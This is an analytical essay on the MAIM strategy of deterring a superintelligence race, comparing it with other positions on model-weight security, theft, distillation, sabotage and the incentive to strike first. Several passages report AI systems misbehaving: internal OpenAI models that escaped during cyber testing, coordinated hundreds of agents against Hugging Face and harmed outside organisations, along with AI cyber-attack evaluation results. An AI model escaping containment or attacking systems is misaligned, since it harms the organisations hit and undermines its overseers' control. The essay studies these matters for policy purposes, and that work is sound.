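Mazarr considers resilience most important, and he thinks the proponents of MAIM have drawn the wrong lesson from the Cold War. In his account, nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, whereas MAIM makes the threat of a first strike permanent. He would prefer to make a first strike futile and to preserve many ways of retaliating against anyone who tried one.

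Agreements on reassurance have at least one modest precedent. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) notes that in November 2024 the U.S. and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Promising not to attack a rival's AI projects would be a much larger concession. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem.

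Mazarr's proposals also conflict with one another. He wants the United States to know as much as possible about China's AI while hiding parts of its own, and if China did the same, both would know less. The larger drawback is that a state that kept its promise could not forcibly stop a rival's project. It would have to rely on its own AI and defences, even if Mazarr were wrong about the speed of the transition.

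Support for resilience extends beyond the rivalry with China. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) recommends making resilience the central goal of all public policy on AI, including policy for jobs and communities. This is not independent support for Mazarr or for Frelinger and Mueller, because their work also comes from RAND.

### Where the alternatives conflict

Aschenbrenner would object to exposure mainly because it hands a rival the secrets and weights behind an American lead. Abecassis objects that MAIM restrains both countries too little, letting them come within a short step of disaster. Addressing either objection would make the other problem worse. Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, described the dilemma in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025). He said a national crash programme might spur China to race, while a moratorium might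 allow China or another country to get ahead and turn the technology into a weapon.

Aschenbrenner and Mazarr would both protect American projects, but Aschenbrenner wanted to preserve a lead, and Mazarr wants to make an attack pointless while the two countries stay roughly even. A foreign government would have trouble telling which purpose a newly fortified data centre served.

Hiding and dispersing projects would undermine Abecassis's plan, which needs computing power to stay concentrated where others can count it. Khoja also wants computing power kept concentrated, so Abecassis is closer to Khoja on this point than to the other critics.

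Much of the disagreement is about how suddenly AI could change the balance of power. Hendrycks, Aschenbrenner and Abecassis all take seriously the possibility that automated research could turn a short lead into a decisive one, though they draw opposite conclusions about security. Mazarr's plan is most attractive if that possibility is remote, but it leaves a country with the fewest ways to respond if a short lead can become decisive.

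| Position | Theft | Strikes and sabotage | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Keep out terrorists and insiders, but do not try to shut out a great power | Keep projects open to sabotage and agree on an escalation ladder | Let rivals see enough to judge the danger, first through spying and later through inspections |
| Harden and deter | Protect weights and ideas even against great powers, and punish theft | Harden projects and threaten retaliation | Hide progress from rivals |
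| Restrain earlier | No separate security standard, but fewer advanced models to steal | Threaten action over chip manufacture or concentrations of computing power, before advanced AI exists | Keep chip factories and large data centres open to monitoring |
| Build stability without sabotage | Greatly improve cybersecurity | Promise not to strike first, and make projects able to survive an attack | Be open about intentions, conceal some facilities and gather more intelligence on rivals |

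## Whether exposure to a rival also means exposure to thieves

Of these four positions, only MAIM deliberately leaves AI projects open to intrusion by a great power. Its proponents still want to keep out terrorists, criminals and disloyal staff, so they need a project that a rival's intelligence service can enter and other attackers cannot, which critics say nobody can build.

The objection that leaving a project exposed to a rival also exposes it to thieves combines two claims. The first is that anyone who finds a weakness can use it, so a flaw that a laboratory leaves in place for one intelligence service may also let in another service or a criminal group. The second is that a rival that steals a model can leak its copy, or someone else can steal it.

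The objection applies only to some kinds of exposure. Weak networks and poorly vetted staff make it easier for a thief to copy the weights, but leaving a data centre above ground, where missiles can hit it, does not.

Both claims have a well-known precedent. The US National Security Agency found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret for years so that it could keep exploiting it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. Within weeks, other attackers had used the tool in WannaCry, which by RAND's account infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. NotPetya, which also used the tool, followed in June and is thought to have cost its victims more than $10 billion. Everyone who ran Windows had remained vulnerable while the agency kept the flaw secret, and one of the world's best-funded intelligence services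 had failed to protect its own secrets.

The comparison has a limit. Windows runs on a huge number of computers, so many people look for flaws in it and profit from finding them. Fewer people study the internal network of a single AI company, although those who do may be very well funded.

### How a third party could get a copy

The most obvious way to steal from an unhardened project is to break in. Terrorists and criminal groups might try, but smaller states are probably more capable thieves. RAND cites a claim, which goes back to a defector's 2015 BBC interview, that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. On RAND's scale, a routine operation by a leading cyber power costs at most $10 million. If the claim is roughly correct, North Korea, which has no part in the standoff between the great powers, could pay for dozens of such operations a year.

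A third party could also get the model from the rival that stole it. No public case matches this exactly, but two leaks come close, because in each the developer lost control of a model after giving a copy to someone else. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. The French company Mistral blamed its January 2024 leak on an employee of a customer with early access.

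An intelligence service would guard a stolen model more carefully than an enthusiastic customer would. To benefit from the model, though, the rival would have to pass the weights to its own developers, whose security might be no better than the victim's. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) also notes that many flagship Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. What Chinese engineers learned from a stolen model might therefore reach the public in a new model, even if the original never leaked.

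Insiders can steal from a project without breaking in. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk but disagreed about the remedy. Some thought model weights could never be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. He had been preparing to use the secrets in China.

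A laboratory can't relax its defenses against a great power's recruits without also relaxing them against everyone else's. An insider working for a foreign government has the same access as one working for a criminal group, and either can sell a second copy of what they steal.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that ten third parties each have a 5% chance of stealing a model, and that their attempts are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If better security cuts each party's chance to 1%, the combined chance falls to about 10%.

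Now add onward leakage. Suppose that one in ten thefts by the rival great power ends with a third party holding the model. If p is each third party's chance of success and r is the rival's, the overall chance that some third party gets the model is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ × (1 − 0.1r).

| Security (illustrative) | Each third party's chance | Rival's chance | Chance that a third party gets the model |
|---|---|---|---|
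| Weak against everyone | 5% | 90% | 46% |
| Strong only against the rival | 5% | 30% | 42% |
| Strong only against third parties | 1% | 90% | 18% |
| Strong against everyone | 1% | 30% | 12% |

Proponents of MAIM want a project that is strong only against third parties. In this example, such a project does nearly as well as one that is strong against everyone, since the rival's easy access adds only about five percentage points. If such a project is possible, the objection is much weaker. But if the flaws that let the rival in nine times out of ten also let third parties in, the realistic choice is between 46% and 12%.

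The result also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that the weakness left for the rival has a 20% chance of becoming widely known, and that each third party has a 21% chance of success if it does and a 1% chance if it doesn't. The average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one direct theft falls from 40% to about 26%, because the thefts are more clustered. Most of the time nobody gets in, but if the weakness becomes known, at least one theft is about 90% likely and the expected number is about two.

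If the ten third parties' chances of success were perfectly correlated, there would be a 5% chance that all of them succeeded and a 95% chance that none did. Correlation therefore makes it less likely that at least one theft occurs, but more likely that many do. Which is worse depends on the stolen model. If a group that wants to make a pathogen could use the model to do so, a single copy could be catastrophic, so the chance of at least one theft matters most for that danger.

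### Whether security can stop terrorists but not great powers

Placing the middle standard at roughly SL3 is an inference, because the proponents have not put it on RAND's scale. Their wording sometimes suggests a higher level. In a newsletter summary of the strategy, Hendrycks and colleagues write that developers must safeguard weights "like classified intelligence". Only SL5 on RAND's scale includes protection equivalent to that for top secret material. A developer who took the phrase literally would try to keep out the great power as well.

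RAND's research gives the middle standard some support. The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked experts how feasible each would be for each class of attacker against an average technology company with only basic security. Eight were probably out of reach for hobbyists, professional hackers, criminal syndicates, terrorists and insiders, but feasible for states. In principle, a laboratory could defend against everything the weaker attackers can do and leave those eight routes open.

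A company that has reached SL3 also has a practical reason to stop there, because SL4 requires much greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. The company might reasonably see SL4 as a different kind of undertaking, with changes to its hardware and possibly to how it builds data centres.

But eight routes out of 38 is a small margin. RAND also warns that its attacker classes are thresholds along a continuum, so some criminal groups will be nearly as capable as some intelligence agencies. Its scores describe the chance that a single operation succeeds, and repeated attempts by the same class of attacker raise the chance that one will. An SL3 system that can "likely" thwart one criminal syndicate is therefore less likely to thwart all of them if twenty try.

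SL3 is also an awkward standard because it covers both insiders and outside hackers. RAND grouped them because defending against each costs about the same, but the defenses only partly overlap. A company could be excellent at keeping out hackers but poor at watching its staff, and still think it is close to SL3.

The middle standard is most convincing for terrorists, who mostly lack a state's money and skills, and least convincing for smaller states such as North Korea, because SL3 is not meant to stop their intelligence services. The proponents could answer that a small state is easier to deter than a terrorist group because it has a government and territory to threaten. Deterrence would work only if the victim noticed the theft and could tell who was responsible.

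### Stronger tools for weaker attackers

RAND classifies attackers largely by how many skilled people an operation can draw on, and AI could narrow the gaps between the classes. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that a shortage of human experts has been the main obstacle to achieving strategic results with cyber operations, and that AI will relieve this shortage.

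Some of the best public measurements come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* says the network has around 20 machines.

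By May 2026, AISI had found that a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. The model also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten. Progress on AISI's shorter tests was just as fast. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them.

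Those networks were much easier targets than a laboratory at SL3. They were small, and the model started with access to them. AISI acknowledges that they also lacked active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests show that AI can do a good deal of work that once required a skilled person, but they do not show that a criminal with a subscription to an AI model could steal from OpenAI.

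Availability matters as much as skill. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos at finding security flaws but, unlike Mythos, was available to anyone. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and that the gap had narrowed by July 2026. It cautioned that this result does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

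On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach Critical, the top level for cyber capability on its own risk scale ("Path to Astra"). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limits the full capabilities to a small group of testers, so most criminals don't have them. But a thief who ran a stolen copy could remove the restrictions and would then have a better tool for stealing again. The calculation above ignores the possibility that one theft could make others easier.

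In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and a few days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). The models were being tested on their cyber abilities at the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 joined the attack.

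Unlike AISI's simulations, this break-in happened at a real company whose staff were trying to protect it. But Hugging Face is not a frontier laboratory defending its most valuable model, and few criminals could afford to run hundreds of frontier agents at once. The incident is stronger evidence about what AI attackers can do than about whether SL3 would stop them.

A laboratory's own AI agents complicate the idea of an insider because they work inside its networks, often with wide access to code and computing power. RAND's SL3 measures include vetting and monitoring employees, and a company would need comparable controls for its AI agents.

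AI also helps defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges that the balance currently favours attackers and may do so for some time. Great powers will have these tools too, so they will probably stay ahead of criminals. AI cannot easily supply a state's other advantages, such as agents inside companies, legal power over suppliers and access to foreign networks that took decades to build. It is therefore more likely to help criminal groups match a routine state operation than a great power's top-priority one.

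That is a problem for the middle standard, because to keep stopping terrorists and criminals, laboratories would have to strengthen their defences as those attackers improved. At some point, defences good enough to stop a criminal group would also stop most of what foreign intelligence agencies routinely do today. That is roughly the situation under Delaney's advice to avoid only SL5. A policy that began at SL3 might have to move towards SL4 just to keep thieves out.

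### How secure the laboratories are now

All this assumes that developers have reached the middle standard, and it isn't clear that they have. Hendrycks and Khoja cite lax security at most laboratories as evidence that well-resourced nations could get in, but lax security rarely lets in only those nations. Wildeford and Delaney thought that China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024, so no laboratory could have claimed to be at that level then.

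Anthropic has been unusually specific about which attackers its security is meant to stop. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under safeguards it calls ASL-3. The security measures were meant to protect the model's weights from criminals, terrorists and most other non-state attackers, but not from sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target the company specifically. This is close to what proponents of MAIM recommend, though it is weaker on insiders. Outsiders have little means of checking the company's description of its own security.

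According to *What Also Happened*, Zvi's blog commentary on the 2026 incidents, OpenAI notified dozens of outside organisations that its models might have harmed or broken into, and Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were together examining tens of thousands of security incidents. These were failures to contain models, not failures to protect weights from thieves, but a company that learns weeks later what its own agents did on its network may also be slow to notice an intruder. After another escape in September, OpenAI paused its most advanced model, and Zvi thinks the company now responds much faster.

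Few thefts have been confirmed. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. If they were right, the breach is a small but direct example of the objection, because someone far less capable than a great power stole research ideas.

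Neither this case nor Ding's involved the theft of a frontier model's weights. That is only limited reassurance, because successful thieves have no reason to announce a theft and companies have reasons not to disclose one. RAND also reports that most intrusions by sophisticated attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state operations they knew about had never become public.

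### Copying a model without stealing it

Reports that China is "stealing" American AI often refer to distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to an existing model and trains another model on the answers. This does not require a break-in or give the developer the original model's weights. It usually produces a cheaper model with some of the same abilities.

In February 2026, Anthropic made one of the most detailed disclosures of alleged distillation, accusing three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. China has rejected American claims about distillation and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them as a pretext to contain Chinese developers.

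It is hard to say how much of China's progress came from distillation. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, seemed to rival OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of about $6 million. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* treats that apparent efficiency with suspicion. Tom's Hardware says the link between distillation and the success of DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi K3 is speculative.

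Closing suspicious accounts has a limited effect. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have also been buying records of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) reports that the security firm Xint found a flaw at OpenAI that could make distillation cheaper.

Distillation campaigns are weak evidence about whether exposure leads to the theft of weights. A laboratory could meet every SL5 requirement against break-ins and still lose some of its advantage to distillation if it sold access to the public. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack routes and recommends limiting how much any one user can ask. But a government's decision to leave laboratories open to a rival's spies would hardly change how easily the rival could question a public chatbot.

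Stolen weights are worth less if a developer can distil much of the model's ability by asking it questions. But nobody outside a laboratory can distil a model that the laboratory keeps for its own use, so a thief would have to take the weights. These models also matter most to MAIM, because a laboratory would probably use its most advanced systems to automate research long before it sold them.

### What a stolen copy is worth

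Instead of stealing a frontier model, a criminal could wait for a comparable open model, which would be free. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Rescorla says the best Chinese models have lagged by six months to a year in the past, though he notes that recent ones compete with the leaders on some tasks. On Epoch's figure, stealing a new frontier model would put a criminal about four months ahead of one who waited.

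Exposing laboratories to thieves may do less harm than critics suppose, because many kinds of misuse may not require a stolen model. Rescorla thinks that open models are already powerful enough for many harmful purposes, and that governments should concentrate on limiting the damage because they can't prevent sophisticated users from misusing the models. An essay in Lawfare similarly argues that three years of export controls on chips did not open a lasting gap, and that several Chinese model families are now at or near the frontier at a fraction of the cost.

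But an average gap is a poor guide to the most dangerous cases. Open models may take much longer to match a sudden advance in one field, as AISI warned about cyber capabilities. Developers of open models might also stop publishing weights. The gap is measured between models that people can test, so it leaves out unreleased models.

A gap of months also matters more if an intelligence recursion greatly speeds up research. Stealing the model that started the recursion would be worth far more than stealing a chatbot that free models will soon match, although a thief would need enormous computing power to take full advantage of it. A smaller state might have some of that power, but a terrorist group almost certainly would not.

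*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) presents a RAND model of how AI capabilities spread, which helps put a value on the delay that security provides. In the model, each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once a leading laboratory has demonstrated the capability, the cost of reproducing it falls as hardware and methods improve, so more actors find it worth acquiring. Policing them may eventually take more work than governments can sustain, even if government policy has not changed.

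Controls that raise the cost of reproducing a model can delay that point but may not prevent it. Sytsma wants governments to use the delay to develop safeguards at later stages, especially on the scarce materials and other inputs needed to turn an AI capability into harm. The framework is deliberately simplified and gives no estimate of how long governments have. It does suggest that a theft would immediately lower the thief's cost from that of reproducing the model to that of a break-in. Exposure would then use up some of the time governments have to prepare.

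Proponents also reply that public release may be worse than theft by a rival. A great power that stole a dangerous model would have good reasons to keep it from terrorists, who threaten it too, whereas published weights are available to everyone. Developers can put safeguards on open models, but users can remove them. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, called such safeguards "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Governments that tolerate the release of powerful open models would be inconsistent if they rejected MAIM only because a rival might steal a model.

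Supporters of open models dispute that the models do more harm than good. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit them, partly because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Hugging Face, for example, used open models to investigate the July break-in after safeguards on the leading closed models wrongly flagged its investigators' work as an attack and blocked it.

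The proponents' comparison is fair for models that a developer would be willing to publish. It is weaker for the models central to the MAIM argument, which a laboratory would keep secret because they were dangerous or gave it a decisive advantage. A developer can choose which weights to release and test them first, but a thief takes whatever is most useful. If a rival stole a secret model and then lost control of its copy, a model that nobody had meant to publish would become public, which is the kind of release the proponents fear.

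## Whether exposed projects would deter a race at all

A government might accept some risk of theft if leaving its projects exposed kept its rivals from racing to superintelligence. Many critics think the race would go on even if the United States and China both kept to the bargain, with neither hardening its projects and each able to sabotage the other's.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

David Abecassis organised MIRI's critique of MAIM around seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawing on earlier work by Mazarr. He found none of them clearly met.

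| Condition | Abecassis's finding | Proponents' reply |
|---|---|---|
| A state cannot reach superintelligence without crossing the red line | Doubtful, because a state could get there by small steps | A recursion is the likeliest route, so it is the right place for a line |
| Rivals can monitor the red line | Unmet, because a recursion might finish before spies noticed it | Most projections give it months or years |
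| Rivals can state the red line clearly | Unmet, because nobody has defined it precisely | Vague lines can also deter |
| Rivals are able to carry out the threat | Doubtful, because sabotage probably only delays a project | Delay and added cost are still useful |
| Rivals are willing to carry it out | Doubtful for open attacks, though gradual escalation could show resolve | Governments will become more willing as they grasp the stakes |
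| The threatened harm outweighs the prize | Probably unmet, because the prize may be world dominance | A racing state would face growing costs and further escalation |
| The racing state weighs costs and benefits | Uncertain, because fear could make leaders either cautious or reckless | No state would race at all costs against a strong response |

Abecassis considers the first three the main problem. The proponents' red line is an intelligence recursion, but developers approach it gradually, in what strategists call salami slicing. They hand a little more of the research to AI each month, and no single month's change looks like a good reason to attack another country.

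Abecassis also finds the argument circular. Proponents hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to allow inspections, but a state may need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could instead threaten a target that is easier to identify, such as the rival's ordinary AI services, but he thinks this would be unprecedented. Leaving projects unhardened reduces the need for inspections, because a state that can enter a rival's networks can look without permission, though its spies would still have to work out what they were seeing.

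Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. They note that no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid, although the American threat of a nuclear response to such attacks has no precise threshold. Delaney similarly notes that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen.

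These examples show that vague threats can work, but everyone immediately notices a blackout or a jet in the wrong airspace, whereas even a company's own managers may not notice a rise in the share of its research done by AI systems. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless, and they expect continuing talks between governments to make the thresholds more precise over time.

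### Whether sabotage would stop a project or only slow it

Abecassis gives three reasons for thinking that sabotage causes delay. One is that developers watch a model's performance closely during training. If somebody corrupts a run, the developers may not notice immediately, but they can resume from the last good copy.

According to Abecassis, Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. He expects AI hardware to be a difficult target too, because it may vary in design and belong to several operators, and because staff who noticed an attack could turn off the power before it spread.

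Abecassis's remaining evidence comes from tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies during a crisis. In two of them, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both slowed down and kept going. He had yet to see a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development.

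This is very little evidence, and none of it measures how long a determined state could keep a frontier project out of action. Saved copies protect against a spoiled training run but cannot replace a destroyed data centre. Stuxnet is one case from a different industry, and the share of centrifuges it damaged does not show how much time Iran lost. Abecassis himself calls the games a limited sample, and their results depend partly on what the organisers and players already believed about sabotage.

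Some kinds of sabotage, such as cutting off the supply of the best chips, might do more lasting harm. Delaney suggests that China might corrupt an American model, or merely claim to have done so, leaving the US government afraid to trust the model with military work. The project would then survive, but it would not give its owner the advantage China feared.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even if it only delays a rival. Whether that is right depends on the size of the rival's lead. China does not have to prevent the United States from ever building superintelligence, only from having it alone. If the United States is L months ahead, and sabotage costs the Americans a months and the Chinese b months, the new lead is

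L − a + b.

Schmidt now credits the United States with a lead of at most six months. If China delayed the American project by six months and suffered no delay in return, a six-month lead would disappear. If each side delayed the other by six months, as the tabletop exercises suggest might happen, the lead would still be six months. If sabotage slowed both countries to 70% of their normal speed, the lead would grow to about 8.6 months, because China would need that long to do six months' worth of work.

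Mutual sabotage would give everyone more time for safety research and negotiation, but it would reassure the weaker state only if that state could do more damage than it suffered. Once a recursion had begun, the attacker might have to keep attacking, since the leader could pull away as soon as the recursion restarted.

A rival also has to believe the attacks will come. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's soil without nuclear weapons. That may overstate the task, since an attacker might need to disable only the few sites large enough for the most dangerous work. Delaney argues that American leaders might assume China was bluffing, because it has issued many "final warnings" over the years that came to little.

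Cyberattacks are the most believable threat because states already carry them out, but they may also be the easiest to recover from. Missiles could destroy a data centre, but a threat to fire them at a nuclear power is much harder to believe. Hendrycks and Khoja's answer is to start small and escalate, which would show resolve but also give the racing state time to repair the damage.

### Whether stopping is better than being stopped

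Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) thought that a rival might race even if sabotage nearly always worked and everyone believed the threat. Their RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, appeared a few days after the MAIM paper. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state that halts its programme suffers "essentially the same" loss as one hit by a MAIM attack, because it loses the programme either way, so it may as well continue and hope the attack fails.

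A formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper on the race to AGI, helps show how serious this is. The paper calculates how large a prize would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

V is the value of the prize, I is the cost of acting, π is the chance of success, and D is the destruction the attacker suffers if the attempt fails. Nuclear deterrence is strong because D is enormous and π is close to zero, so no realistic prize is large enough to justify an attack.

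The formula also fits a race for superintelligence if π is the chance that a project survives sabotage and D is any further harm its owner suffers when the project is lost. Suppose the project costs 1 unit and sabotage works 90% of the time. If the state would lose only its project, D is zero and racing is worthwhile for any prize above 10 units. If the rival would also do 20 units of harm elsewhere, D is 20 and the prize has to exceed 190.

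World dominance would likely be worth more than ten times the cost of the project, so a threat against the project alone is a weak deterrent, even if attacks on it would almost always succeed. Abecassis similarly thinks MAIM would have to rely on threats against things unrelated to AI, which would turn a fairly stable threat of denial into a more dangerous threat of punishment.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a racing state would have to spend heavily to protect its project. In the example, though, doubling the project's cost only raises the threshold from 10 to 20.

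Their position is stronger if stopping brings some benefit. The example has so far treated stopping as worth nothing, but if both countries' projects are exposed, a state that stops can threaten to sabotage a rival that doesn't. If the rival's restraint is worth 5 units, the bar rises from 10 to 60. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related point that racing speeds up both sides while mutual deterrence slows them. Delaney thinks mutual restraint is plausible, because if China were frightened enough to attack American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own projects too.

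Leaving AI projects unhardened can deter a race only while both sides remain exposed, and the deterrent is much weaker if neither side can tell whether the other has really stopped racing.

### Whether rivals could see enough to know when to act

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), considers the difficulty of observing rivals' progress to be MAIM's most serious weakness. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but progress also depends on new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data. DeepSeek's developers credited better algorithms, among other things, for the low cost of their R1 model. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them.

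Arnold also worries that a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before its rivals understood what had happened. By his count, intelligence agencies would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some of them spread over several sites. The spying would itself create tension, because an agent sent to check a rival's progress could easily steal its secrets as well. A state that feared sabotage would also have good reason to spread false information about its own progress.

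Open networks make it easier to follow a dozen laboratories, but they don't make an unexpected discovery easier to recognise. Even under the same policy, the United States and China would be exposed to different degrees. Arnold thinks monitoring is easier for China, because American companies are lax about security and an open society places more limits on counterintelligence. Leading Chinese companies have close ties to the state and are harder to infiltrate, although they publish many of their models.

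Arnold distinguishes two errors. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until China was too far ahead.

Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms, because real bids for dominance should be rare. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of beginning one in any three-month period, and intelligence agencies detect 90% of real bids but also raise a false alarm in 10% of periods without one. Only about 16% of alarms would then be correct, so a government that attacked at every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects.

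Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race carries this danger, which is a good answer if the alternative is a race between hardened projects, since that would be even harder to observe. But the harm from a false alarm also depends on how governments have decided to respond, and a policy of sabotaging dangerous projects makes a false alarm more likely to lead to an attack.

### The temptation to strike early

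The RAND commentators feared that MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each country watched the other obsessively and neither knew when the critical moment would come. Mazarr added that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to block the attack. Its rivals would therefore have to attack before that point, but they would not know when it was coming.

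Arnold describes how this could spiral. Each government might reason that the other will attack if it thinks superintelligence is close, that such an attack would mean defeat, and that it must therefore attack first. Each would know that the other was reasoning the same way.

A nuclear first strike aims to destroy the weapons that the victim would use to hit back. Destroying a data centre, by contrast, leaves the victim's missiles and intelligence agencies intact, so the victim can still sabotage the attacker's project. Striking first would therefore protect the attacker only if the victim needed the damaged AI system to respond.

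A government has more reason to strike early if it expects to lose the chance soon. If it expected a rival's project to remain vulnerable next year, it could wait for better information, but if it expected the project to produce an AI system that could defend itself within weeks, waiting might mean losing its last chance to strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* draws a similar contrast with the Cold War, when a country with a secure nuclear arsenal could wait and survive. In the paper's model, a country that comes second in the race to AGI loses nearly everything and has no credible way to retaliate.

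Leaving projects exposed would probably make small attacks more likely, because a target that a government can damage easily and secretly is more tempting than one it would have to bomb. It might make large attacks less likely, as the proponents argue, and *Against racing to AGI* agrees that deterrence based only on missile threats would be dangerously unstable. The policy therefore makes sense only if small attacks rarely escalate.

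### What Delaney's estimate measures

Delaney's estimate of about 25% is the product of the probabilities that China fears an American superintelligence (0.7), that its attacks then delay American AI by at least six months (0.6), and that the United States backs down (0.6).

Delaney's 25% is closer to the chance that China forces the United States to stop. It isn't the chance that exposure would deter a race, because in the second step China actually attacks, and a successful deterrent would make an attack unnecessary. Delaney mentions that the United States might choose not to race, at least visibly, if it expected to be attacked and to give way afterward, but he gives this no separate probability.

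Delaney describes the result as the chance that these events delay AI by at least six months. But the second step already includes a delay of that length, so his figures imply a chance of at least 42%, whether or not the United States then backs down.

His wording suggests that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. If so, he can multiply the probabilities without assuming that the three steps are "largely independent". If each figure is instead his estimate for that step on its own, the assumption matters a great deal, because the chance of all three could be anything from zero, if the steps tended to exclude one another, to 60%, if they went together as closely as possible.

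The steps are likely to influence one another. A commenter on Delaney's essay noted that China would probably keep up a campaign of cyberattacks only if it saw them working. A war over Taiwan could make one step more likely and another less likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to lead to war. Delaney thinks that attacks on American AI would seem less outlandish once such a war had started, but the United States might also be less willing to back down.

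Small changes in judgement matter too. Lowering each probability by ten percentage points gives 15%, and raising each by ten gives 39%. The same reader preferred 90%, 95% and 70% for low-level sabotage, which gives about 60%. But that reader expected sabotage to delay superintelligence by a few years at most while both countries continued their research, much as in Abecassis's tabletop exercises.

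### What has happened by late 2026

In their TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt predicted that MAIM would become the norm as countries recognised the stakes. They also thought the United States had to make its threat clear to rivals.

Fully autonomous recursion, the activity that supporters of deterrence most want to prevent, has come closer. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is rough because Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work, which was well short of full autonomy. But the increase illustrates the problem of salami slicing, since nobody has said what percentage would justify sabotage.

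No government appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage a rival's AI project in response, or to have admitted doing so. The closest thing is Jacob Stokes's report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. It acknowledges that bombing Chinese data centres would cross a line that neither the United States nor China has crossed with the other. According to the Bulgarian news article *Съветник на Обама*, published by Dir.bg, Stokes does not consider how China would respond. That is a serious omission, because fear of the response is one of the main reasons to doubt the threat.

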